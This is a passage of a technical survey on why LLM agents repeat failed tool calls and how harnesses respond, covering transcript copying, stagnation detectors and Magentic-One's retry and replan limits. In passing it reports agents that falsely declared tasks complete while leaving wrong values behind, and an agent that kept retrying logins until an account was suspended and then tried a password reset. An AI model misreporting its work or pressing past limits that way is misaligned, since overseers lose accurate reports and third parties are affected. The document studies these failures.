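The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked, and measured the probability again ($P_{\text{neutral}}$). This gives a surface-form term, the effect of having the call in the transcript at all, and a meaning term, the further effect of marking it as a failure:

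$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log P_{\text{neutral}} - \log P_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \log P_{\text{failed}} - \log P_{\text{neutral}}$$

The two terms add up to $-G$. A model that learned from the error message would have a large negative meaning term.

Gumaan measured six models from four families, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. The tool calls came from a simulated office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan made each failing call by damaging a correct one, for example by dropping an argument, so that every model faced the same mistakes. Gumaan also tested three of the models on program repair, using real error output from Python.

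The gain was negative for all six models. In the office it averaged −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the call. Nats are the units of natural logarithms, so a rise of 1.03 nats multiplies a token's probability by $e^{1.03}$, or about 2.8. The odds rise by more than this, although Gumaan describes the change as a factor of 2.8 in the odds. For example, when a token's probability rises from 10 to 28 per cent, its odds become 3.5 times higher.

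The increase compounds across tokens, so the whole call becomes millions of times more likely, but its probability was tiny to begin with because any exact string of text is improbable. Gumaan therefore also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The share after the attempt ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for the smallest model.

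Exact repeats were less common. Under greedy decoding, where a model always takes the most likely next token, the models would have reproduced the failed call on 19 per cent of items after the failure and on none before it. Two of the six models would never have reproduced it.

The surface-form term accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. The meaning term was small and varied in direction, with error messages making a repeat slightly more likely in office tasks and slightly less likely in program repair. The models could therefore sometimes use the messages, but copying had a much stronger effect. Rewriting the messages made no measurable difference, even when Gumaan added a hint about how to correct the call. Quoting the failed call again inside the message made a repeat more likely, as did letting the same call fail twice.

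Copying raised the probability of the failed call in the transcript far more than that of the correct call, so the failed call became the more likely of the two. The correct call also gained 4.30 nats on average, because it shared most of its text with the failed one.

### Hiding the call, blocking it or deleting it

If the text of a failed call causes the model to repeat it, a harness can remove that text or stop the model from writing it again. Gumaan tested both remedies and two more familiar ones in full runs with one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model attempted 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The table gives percentages.

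| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Description in place of the failed call | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Failed calls blocked | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Description and blocking together | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33 | 80 | 67 |

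The description names the kind of error without quoting the call. In the earlier measurements on all six models, it removed 76 per cent of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed did at least as well in the models that Gumaan tested it on, so the benefit came from removing the call from the transcript, not from explaining the error. Blocking leaves the transcript unchanged, but the harness prevents the model from completing any string that has already failed.

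The instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of a repeat. Repeats were somewhat rarer in the full runs, but with only 24 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The instruction did raise the success rate by 17 points, though Gumaan does not settle on an explanation.

Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript was the worst option, although earlier work on contaminated retries recommends it. After the deletion, the model gets the same transcript that led to the failed call, and under greedy decoding it makes that call again. Random sampling would vary the calls more, as Gumaan acknowledges. Gumaan concludes that the transcript has to change after a failure, and that the change shouldn't consist of the failed call itself.

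Neither hiding nor blocking the repeated call increased the number of tasks solved. In one task, the model tried to save a converted distance to a file with a call that the harness couldn't parse, and repeated it until it ran out of steps. With blocking on, it made the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. About 18 per cent of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a call, a problem that no change to the transcript would fix.

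Hiding the call can also remove evidence the worker needs. If a note at step 8 recorded only that a write failed because of an unknown column, it would stop the worker from copying its old command. But the worker would also need to know that the missing column was `phone` to look for the column's new name.

### Evidence from larger models

Within each family that Gumaan could compare, the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to all six models predicts no effect at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. How strongly a frontier model would copy its own failed call is therefore unknown.

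Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest controlled test on large models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They controlled how many mistakes a model saw in its own history by replacing its earlier answers with wrong ones. The more mistakes it saw, the less accurately it updated the total at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect when their history contained no errors.

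Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in their context. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of the transcript may also help, because they then approach each turn afresh. The result is a reason not to assume that today's reasoning models copy their mistakes as Gumaan's small models do. However, the test measured whether old errors lead to new ones, which is different from repeating a call that has just failed.

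*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that even larger models, such as Gemini-3-Flash, often repeat a failed call with identical arguments at the next step. On two sets of questions, agents that chose one step at a time repeated a call in 30 to 45 per cent of cases, while agents that planned all their calls first did so in 1.9 per cent on one set and 5.9 per cent on the other. Copying would explain the difference, since an agent that has already planned its next call is less likely to copy the last one. But planning first changes the whole way the agent works, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of copying.

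*SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, reports that the median model responded to 32.9 per cent of error signals. Models successfully switched strategy in 15.3 per cent of cases and escaped from loops in 35.7 per cent. The paper attributes the loops to models' inability to interpret feedback, an explanation Gumaan rejects for small models. The figures show that the behaviour is common, but not whether the paper's explanation or Gumaan's is correct.

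### A clean record of a damaged world

Copying depends on what is in the transcript, but an agent can also go wrong because the transcript doesn't match the world, and cleaning the transcript can make this worse. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through their tasks and saved the transcript and the exact state of the environment. They then edited one or the other and let a model continue from that point.

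Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to find the right entry for each square of a grid, such as a weekly plan, and fills it in. They selected 319 moments when an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from four versions of the transcript, with the wrong value still in the grid. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that were correct at the end.

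With the original transcript, the models got 50.1 per cent of these squares right. Adding a note with no useful content made almost no difference, at 50.6 per cent. A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 65.8 per cent. When Pakhomov and colleagues instead rewrote the transcript to show the agent entering the correct value from the start, the score fell to 43.7 per cent.

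If the models were simply copying from the transcript, we would expect the opposite result, because the rewritten transcript shows the right value where the original shows the wrong one. A more plausible explanation is that the models treated the transcript as a list of finished work and didn't return to a square that looked done. Even this explains only part of the loss, since about two-thirds of it fell on squares that the edit never mentioned, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for that.

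The truthful note also differs from the rewrite in that it comes from the user and makes clear that work remains, and someone has to know the correct value to write it. In total, 71.4 per cent of the runs used all 24 allotted steps, although the gap between the two edits was already present after six steps.

Gumaan's deletion and this rewrite both hide a mistake, and both did harm, probably for different reasons. In Gumaan's runs, deletion returned the model to the point before a failed call, so it made the call again. In AgentCE-Bench, the wrong call had succeeded and left a bad value behind, and the rewrite hid the need to fix it. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the history helped models that don't reason before answering. Neither problem arose in their task, because each turn brought a new word and nothing outside the transcript needed repair.

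A harness that shortens a long transcript could cause the same harm if it records an attempted step as done. Agents also create such mismatches on their own. In the 1,350 AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the saved moments, agents declared the task complete 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid contained a wrong value that the agent had entered, with confirmation that the entry went through.

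The second experiment varied the actual state of the database while keeping the transcript's account of it fixed. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they changed a database. They then set the database to its state before or after the change, and set the tool's reply to report success or failure. The table shows, in per cent, how often the two models together completed the task and how often each model repeated the request.

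| Reply in the transcript | Change in the database | Tasks completed | GPT-5.5 repeated the request | Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Missing | 28.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| Failure | Missing | 45.4 | 46.2 | 90.8 |
| Success | Present | 48.8 | 16.2 | 4.6 |
| Failure | Present | 38.5 | 16.2 | 53.1 |

A success report lowered the completion rate by 17 points when the change was missing from the database and raised it by 10 points when the change was there. The tests covered eight models from four providers, and in six of the eight models the effect of a success report clearly depended on the state of the database.

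The request appears in the transcript in every row, so it can't account for the differences. When the change was already in the database, a false report of failure raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of repetition from 4.6 to 53.1 per cent. This model evidently responded to the message, whereas the wording hardly mattered for Gumaan's small models. Some repetition by large models may therefore be a deliberate retry based on wrong information. According to the failure message, the operation had not taken effect and no data had changed, which is a reason to retry in a way that a missing column is not. The failure message differed from the success message in content as well as truth, which may explain part of the result.

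How often GPT-5.5 repeated a step depended on whether the change was in the database and hardly at all on the reply, which suggests that it often checked the database. But checking did not fully protect it. It completed 40.8 per cent of tasks when the reply falsely reported success for a change that had not been made, compared with 66.9 per cent when the reply truthfully reported failure.

### News that arrives after the plan

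An accurate transcript doesn't help if the agent overlooks the relevant line. In Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026), the developer advocate Garry Trinder argues that a coding agent forms a plan from its training as soon as it receives a task, then interprets any documentation in light of that plan. If a page offers an alternative without contradicting the plan, the agent continues with its original plan.

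Trinder's example is an upgrade of a project built on SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft toolkit. Agents tended to edit the version numbers in one file, although a proper upgrade also changes other files and has to pass through each intermediate version. The documentation included a tip recommending a tool that does all of this, but the agent used it in only one of five runs. After Trinder added a warning that editing only that file would make the build fail, the agent used the tool in all five runs.

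This is an informal test on one task with an unnamed model, and it shows only what the agent did, not how it reached the decision. Trinder advises stating that the current plan will fail and then giving the alternative. Another experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues suggests that giving the alternative may matter more than pointing out the error. On AgentCE-Bench, a note that only flagged the wrong value had no clear effect, while a note with only the right value raised the score by 11.7 points. Both experiments also show that new information can change an agent's behaviour even when it arrives late.

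Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks and recorded whether agents came across them and whether they then opened or ran them. In the terminal and software tasks, the solution was a file in the working directory. In AppWorld, it was a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

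| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2% | 37.1–50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The ranges cover GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. An agent might reasonably avoid a file that looks like a trap or a way of cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what two of the agents wrote after they saw a solution and left it alone, and it found no case in which the agent voiced suspicion. In most cases the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution, but on Terminal-Bench GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it without investigating in 44.6 per cent of these cases, so agents did not always overlook it. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide, since training against cheating could lead a model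 to avoid such files without comment.

The agents were able to use the solutions. On Terminal-Bench, prompting GPT-OSS-120B to reflect when it came across the file containing the solution raised its use of the solution from 37.1 to 53.3 per cent. The model solved 76.3 per cent of tasks when the task prompt contained the solution, compared with 55.9 per cent when it had to find the file. This fits the idea that early information shapes the plan more than late information does. So does the earlier result that disclosing a change before the run recovers most of the loss. But text in a task prompt also carries the user's authority, so timing may not be the only reason the model solved more tasks.

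Habit also seems to play a part. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a dedicated file-editing tool, the agents solved more of the original software tasks but became less likely to use a solution they came across. The researchers suspect that agents with such a tool go straight to editing and examine their surroundings less. More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solution. GPT-OSS-120B used it in 11 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs at low reasoning effort and 37 per cent at high effort.

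A planted solution doesn't make the agent's plan fail, so it is closer to Trinder's tip than to his warning. Agents may treat an error message quite differently. In the migration, the study is most relevant to steps 5 to 7. If the worker listed the table's columns during those steps, the output would include `contact_phone`, and the worker might well carry on without noticing it.

### Rewards for finishing

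Training could make an agent persist by rewarding only completed tasks. Suppose a training task gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and an agent that carries on succeeds with probability $p$. The expected reward is then $p$ for carrying on and 0 for stopping, so the agent does best to carry on however small $p$ is. If reporting that the plan had failed earned a reward of $r$, the agent would do better to stop and report whenever $p < r$. Setting $r$ too high would teach it to give up on tasks it could have solved.

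This is a hypothesis about why real agents persist. None of the experiments described so far varied only the reward for stopping. The closest evidence comes from varying the tasks a model trained on. Engländer and colleagues trained copies of Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld tasks alone or on a broader set of terminal tasks, then tested them on AppWorld with planted solutions. On a single attempt, the narrowly trained copies succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent for the broadly trained copies. But given ten attempts at each task, the narrowly trained copies used the planted solution at least once on only 26.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 41.5 per cent for the broadly trained copies.

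Engländer and colleagues propose that the training examples cause this behavior. In a successful expert run, each tool returns roughly what the expert expected, so a model that imitates such runs learns to fetch information for its plan but gets no practice at noticing when to change it. They tried to correct this by selecting runs that began with exploration, removing files partway through a run and then restoring them, and inserting bad turns that the agent had to recover from. None of these changes made agents more likely to use the solutions.

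Singh and colleagues did get better results by changing their training tasks. They used reinforcement learning and measured completed tasks, while Engländer and colleagues used imitation and measured whether agents followed up on what they found, so the results don't directly conflict. Both studies suggest that agents learn to be rigid at least partly from their training tasks, which is different from learning it from the reward.

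Some evidence doesn't fit the reward hypothesis well. The text of the transcript largely explains the pull towards repetition in Gumaan's models, without assuming a learned reluctance to stop. The weaker models that Singh and colleagues tested tended to retry a broken command and then give up early, which a reward for persistence wouldn't produce. And if Sinha and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning helped the Qwen3 models ignore their past errors, rewarding success may reduce one kind of repetition even if it encourages agents to persist with hopeless tasks.

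A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same mix of possible and impossible tasks, and reward only one copy for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

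## Stagnation detectors

A harness can look for stagnation without knowing why an agent persists. A stagnation detector is software that checks the transcript or another record of the work after each step and raises an alarm when the agent seems to be making no progress. Most detectors look for repeated actions, near-identical steps, an error that doesn't change, or a measure of progress that has stopped rising. Any of these can catch a worker that keeps retrying step 8 of the migration, but none can detect the stale plan before the retries begin.

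### Repeated actions

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a strict definition of repetition. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$, $o_t$ its result, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in formatting. Each step has a signature $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, and the step is a repeat if the same signature occurred earlier in the run:

$$x_t \in \{x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1}\}.$$

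In one example, an agent is counting servers on a grid. It searches three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it found, so the second and third searches repeat the first and return the same coordinates.

Working systems usually tolerate a few repeats before raising an alarm. The documentation page OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* describes the detector in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The detector is on by default and can halt the run. It examines everything since the user's last message and looks for five patterns:

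- the same action gives the same result at least four times;
- the same action leads to an error at least three times;
- two pairs of action and result alternate for at least six cycles;
- the agent sends at least three messages in a row without meaningful progress;
- the model repeatedly reports that the transcript is too long for it.

The detector ignores details such as event IDs but compares the agent's stated thought as well as its command. A worker that writes a new explanation before each identical retry might therefore escape detection.

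Other detectors compare only the calls. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each tool name and its arguments into a short fingerprint, keeps the last 20, and catches a loop within three repetitions. OpenRouter's *Doom-loop detection*, a feature of a toolkit for building agents, counts a repeat only if the model received the result and then made the same call again, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Calls to other tools in between don't reset the count, but a change in the inputs does.

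A detector that ignores the results of calls raises false alarms. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent that makes the same call for three or more turns in a row, which happened in 12.4 per cent of one model's samples. In its example, an agent submitted the command `HEAD NORTH` three times. The rule would flag this even if each command had moved the agent one square north.

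Chen, Singh and colleagues found that 29.9 per cent of the repeated calls made by the small model Qwen3-8B in their main test returned something new. After they trained the model to avoid loops, the share rose to 69.8 per cent. A detector that flagged every repeated call would therefore be wrong more often with the trained model.

### Similar steps

An agent can repeat itself without using exactly the same words. *Improving Methodologies* also compares consecutive passages of an agent's reasoning with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either set:

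$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The detector counts reasoning as stagnant when $J$ exceeds 0.75. Suppose the sets contain the distinct words in each passage. If the worker writes "the write failed so I will retry the phone column" and then repeats the sentence with "again" added, the passages share nine of ten distinct words, and $J = 0.9$. If its second passage is instead "the database rejected the numbers, let me send them once more", the passages share only "the" out of 18 distinct words, and $J$ is about 0.06. The worker intends to retry the same write in both cases, but the detector catches only the first.

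Comparing embeddings would catch more rewording, but it would also make different steps look alike. For example, copying postal addresses and copying payment terms are similar actions on different data.

Similar reasoning and repeated actions don't always occur together. The model that repeated calls in 12.4 per cent of its samples rarely got stuck in its reasoning, while another model failed mainly by returning to plans that hadn't worked.

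### An unchanged error

A third kind of detector ignores what the agent does and watches the error. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *RegoMender*, use one in a system that repairs faulty policies written in Rego, a language for rules about access and security. After each attempted repair, the system runs the standard checks and records $e_t$, which consists of the category of error and the number of errors. It also keeps a streak:

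$$k_t = \begin{cases} k_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } e_t = e_{t-1}, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the streak reaches five, RegoMender restores the version of the code from before the stall. An analyser agent then reviews the earlier reports, considers why the attempts failed, and writes a new diagnosis for the agent that edits the code.

Restarting the streak when the error category changes works well when one fault hides another. In one case, fixing a syntax error revealed that the policy still used a helper module's old name after someone had moved the module. Correcting the name revealed a type error, and fixing that revealed a missing security rule. The error category changed each time, so the streak restarted. In the study's own benchmark, 698 of the 1,159 faults had this chained structure.

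However, the signature is coarse. Any change in it counts as progress, so an edit that raises the number of errors from three to four resets the streak. If an agent corrects one bad reference and exposes another, it has made progress, but the signature stays the same.

### A flat progress measure

The remaining kind of detector needs a measure of the work itself. SearchOS-V1, described by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchOS-V1*, answers broad research questions by having several agents fill in tables from the web. Its coverage $C_t$ is the share of known cells that the agents have filled with a sourced value. (A table with no rows yet adds its columns to the denominator, so it doesn't count as finished.) Its evidence count $E_t$ is the number of findings stored so far. The system declares a stall if neither has changed overall during the last $w$ steps:

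$$C_t = C_{t-w} \quad \text{and} \quad E_t = E_{t-w}.$$

The harness can then correct the agent, assign work to fill the gaps, or stop that line of search. In a run that compiled Spotify's top songs of 2024, coverage rose from 25 to 100 per cent, and two agents received four reminders that their searches were making no progress.

A progress measure can catch an agent whose actions and errors keep changing, but it can miss stagnation if it is poorly defined. SearchOS-V1 stores the same fact from a second website as a new finding, so an agent can keep $E_t$ rising by confirming facts it has already found. Coverage can also mislead because it counts only the rows that the agents have found. In a search for Michael Phelps's medals, coverage reached 100 per cent with 16 rows in the table, while the agents' reports implied about 31 medals. The coordinator noticed and sent agents to find the rest.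 The final table had 35 rows but scored 28.2 out of 100 on a measure that credits a row only if every cell is correct.

A language model can also judge progress, as it does for the progress ledger and stall counter of the multi-agent system Magentic-One.

### The migration under three detectors

Suppose the migration's harness runs three of these detectors. The first uses OpenHands' limits, raising an alarm after three identical actions that each end in an error or four that give the same result. The second raises an alarm when the same error occurs five times in a row. The third tracks the share of the six copying steps (4 to 9) that the worker has completed, and raises an alarm if that share hasn't increased after five actions. The table shows when each detector fires, assuming each attempt is a single action.

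| What the worker does | Repeated action | Unchanged error | Flat progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes steps 5 to 7 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Sends the same write to `phone` repeatedly | Third attempt | Fifth attempt | Fifth attempt |
| Rewrites the command each time but still uses `phone` | Silent | Fifth attempt | Fifth attempt |
| Fails twice at step 8, then continues from step 9 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
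| Writes to a database that creates the missing field | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Checks on a slow copying job and gets the same reply | Fourth check | Silent | Fifth check |

During steps 5 to 7, progress rises from one-sixth to four-sixths, and no action or error repeats. The plan has been stale since step 4, but these detectors measure nothing that depends on the column's name. Detecting the problem this early would require checking the assumed column name directly.

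The worker that skips step 8 is more dangerous than the one that keeps retrying. Step 9 succeeds, so the error streak ends and progress rises again. Step 10 compares the number of records in the two databases, which may match even though every telephone number is missing. The worker then retires the old database in step 12. A rule that blocked step 12 until all six copying steps were complete would prevent this, because only five would be complete. The rule would not help with the database that creates the missing field, because all six steps are completed there.

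### Missed problems and false alarms

Detectors miss agents that vary what they do, as well as agents that advance on a false assumption. OpenRouter warns that its detector misses loops in which the model adds a new timestamp or random value to each call, and text that repeats an idea in different words. Developers can catch the loops with changing values by specifying which inputs matter for each tool, but they have to anticipate which inputs will vary.

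Some failed runs also end before a detector can trigger. The weaker models that Singh and colleagues tested seemed to stop soon after a failure, so few of their runs probably reached a limit of three to five repeats.

The opposite error is to stop an agent that is right to repeat itself. If copying the order histories takes an hour and the worker checks every five minutes, OpenHands' rule would flag the worker at the fourth "still running" reply. The same rule could stop a worker that was waiting for an overloaded database to recover.

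Stagnation detectors handle waiting in different ways. CleverThis's session checks ignore `sleep` commands when counting repeats, treat a session as healthy when the signals are mixed, and rely on an overall time limit to catch what they miss. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection* has a separate detector for polling that returns the same result each time. It first warns the agent and later blocks the call.

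Either approach would work better if the job reported how many records it had copied. Its replies would then change while it was running and repeat if it hung. Including the current time in each reply would hide a hang, because the replies would keep changing after the job stopped making progress.

### What researchers have measured

Judging a detector requires knowing its precision (the share of alarms raised when the agent really was stuck) and its recall (the share of stuck agents that set off an alarm). There seem to be no published figures for detectors that watch running agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a precision of 91.9 per cent for a different kind of tool, which scans an agent's program code for loops without a limit. Across 6,549 projects, 68 of the 74 problems it reported were real.

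Chen, Singh and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing runs with and without an exact repeat. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, 59.5 per cent of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one. A repeat is therefore a warning sign, but a poor reason to stop a run immediately. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48 per cent of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 12 per cent of those without, so stopping its runs at the first repeat would have ended more that went on to succeed than to fail.

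They also tested two responses to repetition with Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks that require many tool calls. One refused exact duplicate calls and returned the earlier result. The other asked the agent to reflect when it was stuck. They compared both with DeLoop, which trains a model to choose the action that later got it out of a loop instead of the one it had been repeating. In all four conditions, the agent summarised its transcript whenever it grew too long.

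| Condition | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Duplicates blocked | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

Blocking repeated calls saved only about 2 per cent of the steps and hardly changed the number of tasks solved, much as Gumaan found with a smaller model. The agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without the block. Training saved more than two-thirds of the steps, but Qwen3-8B solved about as many tasks as before. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Repetition seems to have been more a symptom of failure than its cause, at least for Qwen3-8B.

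The evidence for reminders is thinner. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing DNA sequencing data, tells the model to summarise its work when it repeats a call. The reminder fired 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. These loops arose because the model didn't recognise that it had finished, so a summary was the right response. The same reminder could lead a worker with a stale plan to summarise a migration it hasn't completed.

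Zhang, Gao and colleagues show three SearchOS-V1 runs in which progress resumed after an alarm. They chose these runs as examples and did not repeat them with the detector turned off, so the agents might have recovered without the alarm.

Developers have mostly set stagnation thresholds by judgement. Zhang, Kong and colleagues write that they based RegoMender's limit of five on "practical repair experience". When they removed rollback, the system's success rate fell from 77.9 to 66.4 per cent, but this doesn't show whether a limit of three or eight would work better. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the harness sends a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. The study compared 176 settings but kept this detector the same in all of them, so it provides no evidence about the detector's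 effect.

### After the alarm

An alarm shows that the agent may be stuck, but not why. Waiting can fix a query that failed because the database was overloaded, but not one that failed because a column was renamed. Since the harness often can't distinguish these cases, many systems start with a mild response and strengthen it if the repetition continues. OpenRouter lets developers set separate thresholds for recording the loop, steering the model, blocking the call and ending the run. It warns that if developers block calls without setting a threshold for ending the run, a model can retry the blocked call indefinitely.

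OpenRouter can also give the next turn to a stronger model, which it calls escalation. However, the stronger model only takes a turn at the same job, and the problem isn't reported to a coordinator. A stronger model may be more likely to list the table's columns again, but it would have no more authority than the worker to decide whether `contact_phone` is a suitable replacement.

Changing the context can help if the agent keeps a record of what it has tried. Chen, Singh and colleagues removed the latest call and its result from the transcript at 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs. The model then repeated that call in 48.8 per cent of samples, compared with 3.3 per cent when the record was present. Gumaan likewise found that deleting a failed attempt was the worst of the remedies tested. After an alarm at step 8, a harness could replace the failed commands with a short note that the database has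 no column called `phone`, followed by a fresh list of the columns.

Rollback suits RegoMender because it repairs a file, which it can restore exactly. In the migration, returning to the end of step 7 would undo any damage from the failed attempts, but the column would still have its new name. If the harness also rolled back the transcript, the worker would again rely on the column list from step 2. The new diagnosis may be the useful part of RegoMender's response, but its test did not separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the rollback. A new diagnosis also needs the missing information. RegoMender still gets stuck when a policy depends on private or external code that its tools can't read, because the model invents references that look right but don't work.

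If checking the database again doesn't resolve the problem, the harness should escalate it to the coordinator and include the failed call, the error and the number of attempts. Halting the worker would end the retries, but the customer records would stay frozen until someone who could change the plan learned that the worker had stopped.

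## Limits on retries and replans

A retry limit caps how often a system may repeat a failed action, and a replanning limit caps how often it may remake its plan before it must stop or hand over the task. Both act on a count, so they work even when the harness can't detect why the agent is stuck, but reaching a limit reveals little about the cause.

### The two loops of Magentic-One

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that replans when its progress checks fail. A coordinator called the Orchestrator directs four workers that browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

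In the outer loop, the Orchestrator starts a task ledger with four lists: facts it has verified or taken from the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then adds a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to a worker. The plan is a hint, and no agent has to follow it exactly.

The work happens in the inner loop. In each round, the Orchestrator records in a progress ledger whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which worker should act next, and what that worker should do.

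If the Orchestrator judges that the team is looping or has stopped progressing, it adds one to a stall counter. When the counter exceeds a threshold, set at two in the experiments, the Orchestrator returns to the outer loop. There it reviews what went wrong and what it learned, updates the facts and guesses, and revises the plan. Every worker then clears its context and starts again. Work stops when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the system reaches a cap on attempts or time. The Orchestrator then reviews the transcript and the ledger and returns either an answer or its best guess.

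In the migration, the entry "the table has a column called `phone`" would be listed among the verified facts, because the worker saw the column at step 2. The Orchestrator can correct that entry when it replans, but it doesn't have to. If it attributes the failures to an overloaded database, the entry stays. The workers have meanwhile cleared their contexts, so they no longer have the evidence against the entry unless the Orchestrator copied the error message into the ledger.

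Fourney and colleagues ran their tests between August and October 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The stronger configuration scored 38 per cent on the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark of problems that often need several tools. On GAIA's validation questions, performance fell by 31 per cent when the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent acted next. This change removed the ledgers, the plan, the loop detection and the explicit instructions at once, so it doesn't show how much the stall counter contributed.

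In the error analysis, GPT-4o wrote a post-mortem on each run, labelled the causes of trouble and merged similar labels. The most common label was for agents that continued unproductive actions without changing strategy, for example by repeating a failed web search. The next most common was for results that the team accepted without checking. The stall counter evidently didn't eliminate repetition, although it is designed to allow some.

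During development, a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to one of the test websites. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. A retry limit would have prevented the suspension only if it had been set below the number of failed logins the site allowed.

### The counters in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework now includes the same design under the name Magentic orchestration. The engineer Evan Mattson announced in Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) that it was stable in Python and .NET. His sample sets limits of 10 rounds, 3 stalls and 2 resets, which he calls guardrails. The table is based on Microsoft's documentation.

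| Limit | Sample value | What raises the count | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 10 | Each round of coordination | The work ends and the manager writes a final result |
| Stalls | 3 | Each consecutive round without progress | Going over the limit triggers a reset and a new plan |
| Resets | 2 | Each time the manager resets the plan | The work ends and the manager writes a final result |

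The framework calls the Orchestrator the manager. The stall count has to exceed the limit to trigger a replan, so with a limit of three, the fourth stalled round in a row should trigger one. The count presumably then returns to zero, because otherwise the first stalled round under the new plan would trigger another replan.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify whether a productive round resets the stall counter or only lowers it by one. It calls the stalled rounds consecutive, which implies that progress ends the count. An older edition defines the limit as the maximum number of rounds without progress, which is also ambiguous. If a team repeatedly stalls for two rounds and then makes progress for one, a counter that resets would never exceed two, but a counter that drops by one would reach four in the eighth round and trigger a replan.

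The limits also interact. A team that never made progress would spend four rounds on each plan, and two resets allow three plans, so it could use 12 rounds. The documentation also doesn't say whether the round count carries over after a reset. If it does, the limit of ten would end the work two rounds into the third plan.

In Microsoft's outline of the process, the manager combines the workers' outputs into a final result whether the work succeeds or reaches any of the limits. The framework sends notifications of new plans, replans and updates to the progress ledger, but Microsoft lists no notification for reaching a limit. A program that calls the workflow should therefore check the last progress ledger, which records whether the manager considered the request satisfied. Otherwise the program could treat a summary of an unfinished migration as a report of a finished one.

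Developers can also have the workflow pause for a person to approve or revise each plan. After a stall, the person receives the proposed plan, the latest progress ledger and a flag showing that a stall prompted the replan. Someone who knew about the renamed column could correct the plan then. The pause is on by default in .NET and off by default in Python. Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well the orchestration works outside Magentic-One's original design.

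### What a retry count reveals

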